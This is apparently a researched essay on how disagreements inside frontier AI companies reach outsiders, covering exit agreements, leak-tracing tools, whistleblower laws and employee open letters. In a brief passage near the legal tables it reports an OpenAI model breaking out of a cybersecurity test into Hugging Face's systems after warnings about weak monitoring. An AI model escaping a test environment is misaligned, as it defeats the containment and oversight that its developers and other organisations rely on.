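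| Resignation with a statement | Days to months | Usually good | Poor | Only one side of the argument |
| Resignation without one | Same day | Almost none | None | People leave for many reasons |
| Long press investigation | 16 to 29 months | Good | Fair | Depends on who agrees to talk |
| Lawsuit | About two to five years | Very detailed | Fair | Happens only if somebody sues |

In the OpenAI crisis, the unnamed insiders were more reliable about events than about motives. They were right that staff were arguing about safety and that the board had talked to Anthropic, but they could not explain why four directors had voted as they did, because very few people had seen Sutskever's memo. Whether a source has direct knowledge of the deliberations matters a great deal when a leak concerns motives.

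Resignations are usually the best early source on what a dispute was about if the person names a decision, as Hitzig and Kalinowski did but Sharma did not. But people who resign can rarely show how many colleagues agree with them, and they often speak after the decision. Of the twelve disputes, only the ones over Project Maven and adult content clearly became public while the company could still change its mind about the specific plan. The advertising dispute is borderline, since OpenAI could still limit or withdraw the ads.

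Lawsuits reveal disputes too late to inform most practical decisions. By the time Sutskever testified about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, the model was two years old and OpenAI had released several better ones. His testimony is more useful for judging whether to trust the company's leaders with later releases, since the same chief executive was still in charge.

### Why OpenAI's disputes are the best known

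Eight of the twelve disputes took place at OpenAI. The list is not a random sample, and journalists have paid OpenAI unusual attention since it launched ChatGPT. Several features of the company also make its disputes easier to see. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman recruited researchers by telling them he shared their fears about AI and by presenting OpenAI as a nonprofit that would put safety first. Staff who joined for that reason can accuse the company of breaking a promise, which is easier to explain to the public than a technical objection. Many can also find work at a competitor.

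The company's outside directors held no shares and could dismiss the chief executive, so a quarrel among a few executives could become a public crisis. Musk had a personal grievance and the money to fight a long case. Without his lawsuit, Sutskever would not have been cross-examined.

OpenAI may also have had more serious disputes than other developers. If Sutskever and Murati were right that Altman told colleagues contradictory things, he would have caused quarrels that another leader might have avoided. Altman denies being dishonest, but even by his account, relations at the top broke down badly enough for the board to dismiss him. No other large developer is known to have had a comparable crisis.

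Meta's staff have had more concerns than its quiet reputation suggests. Authors sued the company for training its Llama models on their books, and documents that emerged in January 2025 showed employees worrying about the use of pirated copies. One engineer had written in 2023 that downloading them on a company laptop didn't feel right. Outsiders had heard almost nothing of these objections for about two years. Meta argued that the training was fair use, and a judge largely agreed in June 2025. Yann LeCun, its long-serving chief AI scientist, waited until he was leaving to say that staff had "fudged a little bit" the test results of Llama 4, about nine months after its release.

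Google DeepMind belongs to a much larger company, and no independent nonprofit board can dismiss its leaders. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had negotiated for years for more independence from Google, without success. Neither side had any reason to publicize the talks while they continued. Gebru's case and Project Maven show that Google's staff sometimes speak out, but there is less evidence about arguments among DeepMind's senior researchers over whether a particular model is safe to release.

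At least half of the twelve founders of xAI, Musk's AI company, had left by February 2026. Most made friendly public statements, but some former employees told reporters anonymously that the company neglected safety, which suggests that those statements were incomplete. Musk controls the company and has little need to persuade a board, so a dispute there may end quickly with someone's departure and leave few documents.

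Anthropic probably has fewer arguments about whether advanced AI is dangerous, because its founders left OpenAI partly over that question and have hired people who share their concern. Its staff could still disagree about how fast to develop AI or which customers to accept. Those who believe in the company's purpose may also prefer to argue privately, as Hirschman's account of loyalty predicts. Coxon's resignation shows that at least one employee thought Anthropic was failing to meet its own standards, and Sharma's letter hints at a similar view.

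The companies have not faced the same questions in court, so the fairest comparison leaves out what only a lawsuit could reveal. OpenAI still has more public resignations over named decisions than the others, so the difference is unlikely to be entirely a matter of visibility, though nobody can calculate how much of it is. Silence at the other companies may not mean there were no disputes, since Meta employees' objections came to light only after authors had sued over something else.

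## What keeps disputes inside AI companies hidden, and do whistleblower laws help?

Technology companies routinely make new staff sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal information the company has not made public. An employee who loses an argument at an AI company can therefore usually tell outsiders "I think we are moving too fast", but not which test the model failed or who overruled the testers. Outsiders can't check such a general worry, and the company can easily dismiss it.

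A non-disparagement agreement is broader than a confidentiality agreement because it forbids criticism even when the criticism relies only on public information. Some also forbid signers from revealing that the agreement exists. Outsiders therefore may not be able to tell whether former employees are silent because they have no complaints or because they signed such an agreement.

The company can use shares to enforce all this. Staff at AI start-ups receive much of their pay as equity, which they can't sell on a stock exchange while the company is private. They usually wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy employees' shares. If the company decides who may take part, it can keep a critic from selling for years without confiscating any shares.

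### How OpenAI's exit agreements came out

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024. To keep the equity he had already earned, he was supposed to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He refused, which left him free to talk about the terms.

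On 17 May, the week Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, the news site Vox reported that the company's exit papers forbade departing employees to criticise it for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity.

Sam Altman answered the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. On 22 May Vox published documents that were hard to reconcile with his claim not to have known. Altman had signed papers in April 2023 for the company that held employees' shares, and these gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel a departing employee's equity or block its sale. OpenAI had also given some departing employees only seven days to sign their exit agreements. Altman may not have read the papers closely, but the threat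 to cancel equity was standard in OpenAI's paperwork.

OpenAI changed course within about a day. It told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most people who had already signed it. The exceptions were people with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise them. Ordinary confidentiality agreements stayed in force.

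So the secret depended on everyone who left taking the money, and it lasted only until one person refused and a reporter found out. In Granovetter's terms, Kokotajlo had a threshold of zero, meaning he was willing to act even if no one else had. Once OpenAI released the others from their agreements, they all had less to lose by speaking.

In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of that company's severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms, and said that people who had signed them were free to say they had. The same month, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right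 to make disclosures that the law allows.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released former staff from non-disparagement agreements, 13 people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees among them all signed anonymously.

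The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws protect reports of illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were legal. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop punishing critics through their equity
- to set up an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
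- to let staff criticise the company publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- to refrain from retaliating against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and it had set up a hotline for anonymous concerns. A hotline run for the company meets only part of the second request, since it doesn't send concerns to a regulator or an independent body.

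Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic but criticized the signers for not connecting their fears to particular products or decisions, though it allowed that their contracts might be the reason. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint to the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

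That complaint turned out to be closer to the truth than the denial. Keach Hagey's March 2025 investigation reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety committee's approval, according to a summary in *Anonymous Sources*, a list of cases kept by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. In June 2024, though, outsiders had a former employee's vague claim and a large company's flat denial. Confidentiality agreements make this situation common because they keep former employees from giving the details that would let a reader judge who is right.

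### Small circles and searches for leakers

People can't object to a project they don't know about. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had begun restricting sensitive work to small groups, and that while developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who had been cleared for it. Such restrictions reduce the number of people who might object and make each of them easier to identify.

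Suppose a newspaper quotes an internal document that 200 employees could open, and later quotes another that 150 could open. If only six people could open both, the company has six suspects. A person would need days to check the access records for every article, but software can do it in minutes.

OpenAI has reportedly built such software. In February 2026 The Information reported that the company's security staff paste a news article into a special version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' emails and Slack messages. The tool searches for files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* notes that the account came from one person familiar with the matter, and that nobody outside knows whether the method has caught anyone. AIWI's listing of the case relies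 on the same reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Other evidence makes the account plausible. OpenAI had earlier advertised for investigators to "detect, analyze, and mitigate potential insider threats", according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers*. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after reportedly checking their personal phones, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). In early 2025, Meta dismissed about 20 people for leaking, The Verge reported.

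The tool could deter leaks even if it has never identified anyone, because employees only have to believe that it might. It probably also makes the leaks that still happen less precise. A careful source will describe a memo instead of handing it over, and a careful reporter will paraphrase it, so readers lose the exact words that made the leaked exchange about OpenAI's economic research so informative.

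Many insiders still talk. AIWI selected 30 cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 as concerning AI safety. In most of these, staff went to the press. The number of insiders behind a story ranged from one to more than 30, and members of a large group are harder to identify. Eight people told the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, and more than 30 current and former xAI workers described users' requests for sexual images of children. AIWI says it found more anonymous cases in that year than named ones in almost a decade. This fits the idea that fear leads some insiders to speak anonymously and keeps others silent. But the comparison is rough, because AIWI chose its cases and campaigns for whistleblowers, and some of its entries involve named people or government officials.

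### Loyalty, careers and visas

Contracts and searches matter most to people who already want to speak. Many employees don't want to, out of the loyalty that Hirschman described. An engineer who thinks a rival company would be more reckless has a further reason not to embarrass their employer.

Some employees who would not stay quiet out of loyalty do so because they fear for their careers. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a researcher who has publicly criticised one may worry that the others will see a risk in hiring them. In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, then head of OpenAI's mission alignment team, criticised the company for sending legal demands to its nonprofit critics. He began by saying that he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". OpenAI kept him, and made him "chief futurist" when it dissolved his team four months later. One case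 can't show that the fear is exaggerated, especially since the legal tactic he criticised was already public. If a senior employee with a public reputation felt his career was at risk, junior staff probably feel even more exposed.

Many AI researchers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which tie them to an employer. If the employer dismisses them, they generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had contracts barring them from working for a competitor for up to a year. California does not enforce such clauses, which may be one more reason American disputes so often become public through resignations.

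### The case for secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private. A competitor who learned how a new model was trained could copy in weeks what took a year to discover. Theft is a bigger worry, because anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Foreign intelligence services are among the outsiders who would most like to read an AI company's internal arguments. Governments also want tighter control. In September 2026, two US senators proposed that the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and guard against insider threats, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

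Disputes also involve people who never agreed to publicity. When an employee alleges that a colleague ignored a danger, or a company accuses the employee of misconduct, fairness to both sides may require silence until someone has investigated. OpenAI and Ryan Beiermeister still give incompatible accounts of her dismissal, and outsiders can't judge between them without personnel files that should probably stay confidential.

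Employees may also argue more freely if they trust each other not to repeat what they hear. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes a spokesperson who spoke of "the trust essential to our work" after OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. The Federal Reserve's experience with publishing transcripts suggests that if every meeting at a company leaked, staff might keep more of their disagreements to themselves.

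These reasons justify secrecy about weights, training methods, unreleased products and colleagues' private affairs, but not a lifelong ban on former employees criticising the company or secrecy about the agreement itself. OpenAI gave up both demands within a week of the first report. The Right to Warn letter accepted that trade secrets need protection. Some disclosures are harder to judge. If testers find that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon and managers want to release it anyway, the public has a strong interest in knowing, but a detailed account of the test could help someone misuse the model. Letting employees give such an account to a regulator in confidence avoids much of this problem, which is the main argument for whistleblower laws that direct reports to officials.

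### What California protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has the most detailed rules for AI staff. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI.

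The strongest protection goes to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A cyberattack of any size doesn't count if a person directed the model to carry it out.

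SB 53 protects covered employees who go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not those who go to a journalist. Other employees have to rely mainly on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts, including breaches of SB 53. Neither law clearly covers contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. Early drafts of SB 53 included contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

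SB 53 makes a retaliation suit easier for an employee to win than an ordinary lawsuit. The employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is small for the large developers the law covers, which have revenues above $500 million. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000, while fines for other breaches of SB 53 can reach $1 million.

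Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these concerns, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report to their officers and directors every quarter. In 2023 OpenAI's outside directors learned of executives' doubts through private memos and screenshots, so a regular report could help a board find out sooner. Such a report would not cover most of what those directors heard, because complaints about a chief executive's honesty are not reports of catastrophic risk.

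Little of what employees report will reach the public. SB 53 exempts their reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn how many reports the office reviewed without learning which companies they concerned.

### Other states and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower section like the one in California's SB 53, so staff rely on the state's general labour law. That law protects current and former employees, and many contractors, who tell a supervisor or public body about an illegal act or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It is more generous than SB 53 in one respect, because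 it sets no minimum number of deaths. LawAI notes that a danger of significant harm to one person can be enough.

Illinois passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315, in July 2026, also effective at the start of 2027. The state's general Whistleblower Act already protects employees who in good faith report an illegal practice or a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. Few of the largest developers' research staff work in Illinois, so the protection may matter less there than in California or New York.

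The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider group of people, including employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for helping them. It protects a narrower set of reports, which must concern breaches of the EU laws it covers. Those have included the AI Act since August 2026. People can report internally or to the authorities, and the directive also protects disclosure to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. In November 2025 the AI Office, which supervises the most capable models for the European Commission, opened an encrypted online tool that accepts anonymous reports, in any official EU language, of suspected breaches. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but European law probably would not help much if a Californian employer then dismissed them.

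### The federal bill

No US law protects AI whistleblowers nationwide. In May 2025, three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by the Republican Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would do so. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, a breach of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to regulators, the attorney general, Congress or their own managers. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they would need to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law.

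Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending in November. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress is still negotiating. If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to propose the protections again.

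A House draft from June also contains whistleblower protections, but it would override state laws on AI model development for a period of three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Depending on the final wording, employees might gain federal protection but lose some of the protection California gives them.

### A lawful decision that an employee thinks is reckless

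Suppose an engineer believes that two weeks is too short to test a new model before its release. The release is legal and follows the company's published safety plan. The engineer can't name a disaster it would cause, but thinks that managers are being reckless and that regulators should know.

| Law | Who it protects | For reporting what | To whom | Does it protect the engineer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
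| California, SB 53 | Staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | Danger of a catastrophe, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | No |
| California, general law | All employees | Any illegal act | Government agencies, managers | No |
| New York, general law | Current and former employees, many contractors | An illegal act, or a substantial and specific danger | Supervisors, public bodies | Only with a specific danger |
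| Illinois, general law | Employees | An illegal act, or a substantial and specific danger | Government agencies, managers | Only with a specific danger |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff | Breaches of EU law | Internal channels, authorities, sometimes the press | No |
| Federal bill (not yet law) | Current and former employees, contractors | Illegal acts, security weaknesses, neglect of a specific danger | Regulators, Congress, managers | Only with a specific danger |

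None of these laws protects disagreement by itself. Legislators have a reason for this, because companies would have few secrets left if employees could disclose confidential information whenever they disagreed with a decision. But most of the known disputes at AI companies were disagreements of this sort. Zoë Hitzig objected to advertising and Caitlin Kalinowski wanted more deliberation over a military contract, and neither accused OpenAI of a crime. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect Beiermeister's objection to adult mode either, because the law doesn't count harm to children from sexual content as a catastrophic risk.

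SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety plans, so if the plan says four weeks of testing and managers allow two, an engineer can report a breach of the law. The law therefore covers more disagreements at a company that makes precise commitments than at one that makes vague ones. This may give cautious lawyers a reason to keep the commitments vague.

A recent case shows how uncertain the threshold can be. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two employees had warned months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from 20 members of Congress that Constantin describes. The letter, citing the *New York Times*, says executives replied that testing had to move fast to keep the models' release on schedule. Outsiders learned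 of the dispute only after the break-in, and members of Congress complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter. To take their concern to the California attorney general without alleging a breach of the law, the two employees would have needed reasonable cause to believe that poor monitoring could lead to a catastrophe on SB 53's scale. Some safety researchers would say that it could, but no lawyer could have promised the employees that a court would agree.

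Some organisations do protect plain disagreement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its employees file a "differing professional opinion" against an official position without alleging that anyone broke a rule. A panel reviews the objection, and the agency can publish the file if the objector agrees. Outsiders can then see what the dispute was about and what each side argued, although usually after the agency has decided. No law requires AI companies to have a similar procedure.

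### Which developers publish their reporting rules

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires, but outsiders can judge the promise only if the company publishes it. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, five months after the reports about its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

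Anthropic had published some commitments without the full policy. In the October 2024 version of its safety plan, it promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the plan and said that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses existed. This answers the Right to Warn letter's first request fairly directly, at least on safety.

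SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal reporting channel and to tell covered employees about their rights, but it doesn't require them to publish the channel's rules. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models suggests that companies tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and make it easy to find, such as on a website. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

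A company's published rules are little guide to how it treats the people who use them. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline and a public policy when its employees warned about monitoring. A monitor would learn more from how many concerns staff raised each year, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who raised them still worked there a year later.

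## How much objection never reaches outsiders?

No frontier AI developer publishes a count of the objections its staff raise, so the best estimates of what share stays hidden come from ordinary companies. Economists have estimated how much corporate fraud is never discovered. Fraud differs from disagreement, but the figures give a starting point, and three letters that AI employees have signed since 2023 offer a rough check.

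### What outsiders miss at ordinary companies

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent. The prospect of payment raised the employees' share. In health care, where the government pays informants part of what it recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, against 14 percent elsewhere. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or ended up with different duties.

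All of these frauds had been exposed, so they couldn't show how many had gone undetected. To estimate that number, the three economists used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited the energy company Enron. Andersen's clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely, and regulators and journalists were watching too. A fraud at one of these companies was therefore much more likely to be exposed than a fraud elsewhere.

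Suppose a share f of all companies commit fraud, and outsiders normally catch a share d of the frauds. They then catch f × d of ordinary companies. If they catch a larger share, D, of the frauds at Andersen's former clients, they catch f × D of those companies. Dividing the first figure by the second removes f, which nobody knows, and leaves d/D. With invented numbers, if outsiders catch 2 in 100 ordinary companies and 6 in 100 former Andersen clients, d/D is one third. D can't be more than 1, so d, the normal detection rate, can't be more than one third.

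*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) estimates that the share of frauds detected in normal times is also about one third, so at least two thirds stay hidden. That estimate of hidden fraud would be too high if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, although earlier research had found little difference between them. The new auditors probably missed some frauds too, which would make the hidden share larger than estimated. A very rough combination of the two studies suggests that employees expose only about 6 percent of all frauds.

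In 2011 a survey by the Ethics Resource Center, an American research group, found that 45 percent of workers had seen misconduct in the past year. About 65 percent of these witnesses reported it, mostly to someone inside the company, and about 18 percent of those who reported it ever went outside. So about 12 in 100 witnesses told an outsider. Much of this misconduct was minor, and people may be more willing to go outside over something serious.

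If ten people saw the same thing and each independently had a 12 percent chance of telling an outsider, there would be a 72 percent chance that at least one of them did. Large frauds often involve that many people, yet most stay hidden. Witnesses probably don't decide independently, because they have the same manager, the same contract and the same shares to lose. What they tell an outsider may also never become public, since a regulator may do nothing.

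Secrecy agreements keep some complaints from reaching outsiders. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr, examines reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers anonymously. After California, Illinois and New Jersey stopped employers from using such agreements to conceal unlawful conduct, ratings fell compared with those in other states, and more reviewers wrote about sexual harassment. The agreements had apparently discouraged people from complaining even anonymously.

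### From fraud to disagreement

Fraud is probably easier for outsiders to discover than internal disagreement. Regulators and lawyers look for fraud, the law protects people who report it, and some informants earn large rewards. Fraud also leaves false figures in the accounts, where auditors can find them. An engineer who thinks a release is premature would earn no reward for telling outsiders, and the disagreement wouldn't appear in the accounts.

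Other differences could make disagreements easier for outsiders to learn about than fraud. People who commit fraud try hard to hide it, whereas colleagues may disagree in front of dozens of others. AI companies also attract far more reporters than most companies of their size, and their staff can find other jobs more easily.

The Supreme Court's docket books, which recorded disagreement directly, suggest a similar proportion, with more than three quarters of the justices' private disagreements staying hidden. Two thirds is therefore a reasonable first guess at the share of serious disputes in AI companies that outsiders never hear about. It is only a guess, because the evidence is about accountants and judges, but a figure well below half would be surprising.

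### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next day's launch of *Challenger*. They feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. The forecast was far below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol recommended waiting for warmer weather.

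NASA's managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour to talk among themselves. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then returned to the call and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke, although several of Thiokol's engineers still thought the launch was dangerous. The next morning the seals failed and *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

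The senior NASA officials who gave final approval for the launch didn't know about the argument, but outsiders learned of it within a month. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had refused to sign the launch recommendation, told the presidential commission about it at a closed session on 10 February. Ten days later National Public Radio broadcast a detailed account from unnamed engineers. Thiokol demoted McDonald, then reversed the demotion after members of Congress protested.

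One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned managers in a July 1985 memo that the seals could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The memo stayed inside the company for about seven months, while the shuttle flew several more times. If the seals had held again in January, both the memo and the conference call would probably have stayed private. Most objections to risky decisions stay private in this way, because most of those decisions turn out all right and nobody then holds an inquiry.

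Even if outsiders had heard of the dispute in time, they might not have been able to judge who was right. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that over several years engineers and managers had together come to accept damage to the seals as normal. The engineers' evidence about temperature was also incomplete, and one of the worst leaks had occurred on a warm day, so a journalist with a full transcript would have known who objected and why, but not that the objectors were right.

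### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

Unlike Thiokol's engineers, AI employees have objected in letters with a public count of signatures. In the most lopsided case, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Sam Altman returned. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that the company was almost united.

But Mira Murati's name was first on the letter, and Ilya Sutskever's was also near the top. Most of the board's evidence against Altman had come from these two, and they still signed a letter demanding his return, so the signatures of junior staff are weak evidence of what they thought of him.

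Staff had several reasons to sign regardless of their opinion of Altman. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. Business Insider reported that December that some people had felt pressure from colleagues to sign, and that few wanted to work for Microsoft. Many signers had also had little time to form a view of Altman. The Information reported that OpenAI had grown from 375 employees in February to 770, so at least half the staff had been there less than a year.

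The letter was a good guide to what would happen that week, since a board can't run a company that everyone has left. But it showed little about employees' opinions on safety, because signers weren't asked about that. Within seven months, Jan Leike and several other safety researchers had resigned, and 11 current and former employees had signed the Right to Warn letter.

### The military letter of February 2026

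In February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI over similar terms. Employees of both companies published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse the same uses. They wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", which is close to Kuran's theory. The organisers tried to let employees see how many others agreed by verifying each signer's employment and allowing people to sign anonymously.

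The number of signers rose quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 160 from Google and 40 from OpenAI on the evening of 26 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450, and Kim's *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발* (2026) put the total at 957 by 4 March. Some later signers may have been waiting for others to go first, as in a cascade, but many had probably only just heard of the letter.

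Even 957 is a small share of the two workforces, since Google's parent company alone employs nearly 200,000 people. Most don't work on AI and may never have seen the letter. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven in 2018. The smaller number in 2026 could mean that Google's staff had become more comfortable with military work, or that they were more afraid, because Google had dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after protests over its contract with the Israeli government.

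More than 100 Google AI employees wrote directly to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and outsiders know of the letter only because the *New York Times* obtained it, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines*. Nolan's (2026) *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* reports that in March, Dean joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees who supported Anthropic in court.

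Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April. Two objections inside its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, became public only later. In July, Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* described fighting the deal from within, including a lunch with Dean and a proposed framework for government contracts that the company never evaluated. The research engineer Sofia Liguori stopped work the day after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday, which would have looked like an ordinary absence to anyone who didn't know why. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported her objection in October, when she resigned. Outsiders know about both objections because the objectors left and chose to explain themselves. They may have no evidence of objections by colleagues who stayed.

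### How many signed "Pacing the Frontier"?

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, AI employees published the largest of the three letters. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the first day's list online, with 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signers, according to Willison.

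In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi quotes Andrew Trask's calculation of the share of staff who signed. Trask divided the number of signers at each company by the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers on 28 July | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
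| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

An estimate that signers made up 8 to 10 percent of frontier staff therefore fits Anthropic but not the three companies together. LinkedIn may overstate the workforce, since people can list an employer without working there. Earlier in 2026 the *Financial Times* put OpenAI's staff at about 4,500, rising to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to TechSpot. If OpenAI had 4,500 staff, its share would be almost 8 percent, but the combined share would rise only to about 5 percent. The combined share would reach 8 to 10 percent only if all three LinkedIn figures were about double the true numbers.

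The right denominator also depends on the question. A monitor who wants to know what researchers think should leave out sales and legal staff, and the share of researchers who signed may well be above 10 percent. thezvi notes that the letter did better among prominent people than among staff in general. The 90 percent or more of staff who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree with the letter. Many may not have heard of it on its first day, and others may never sign petitions.

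### Was signing it dissent?

Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who signed the letter were mostly agreeing with management rather than dissenting. Both companies endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing may have taken more courage at Google and Meta, whose chief executives didn't sign. xAI had almost no visible signers.

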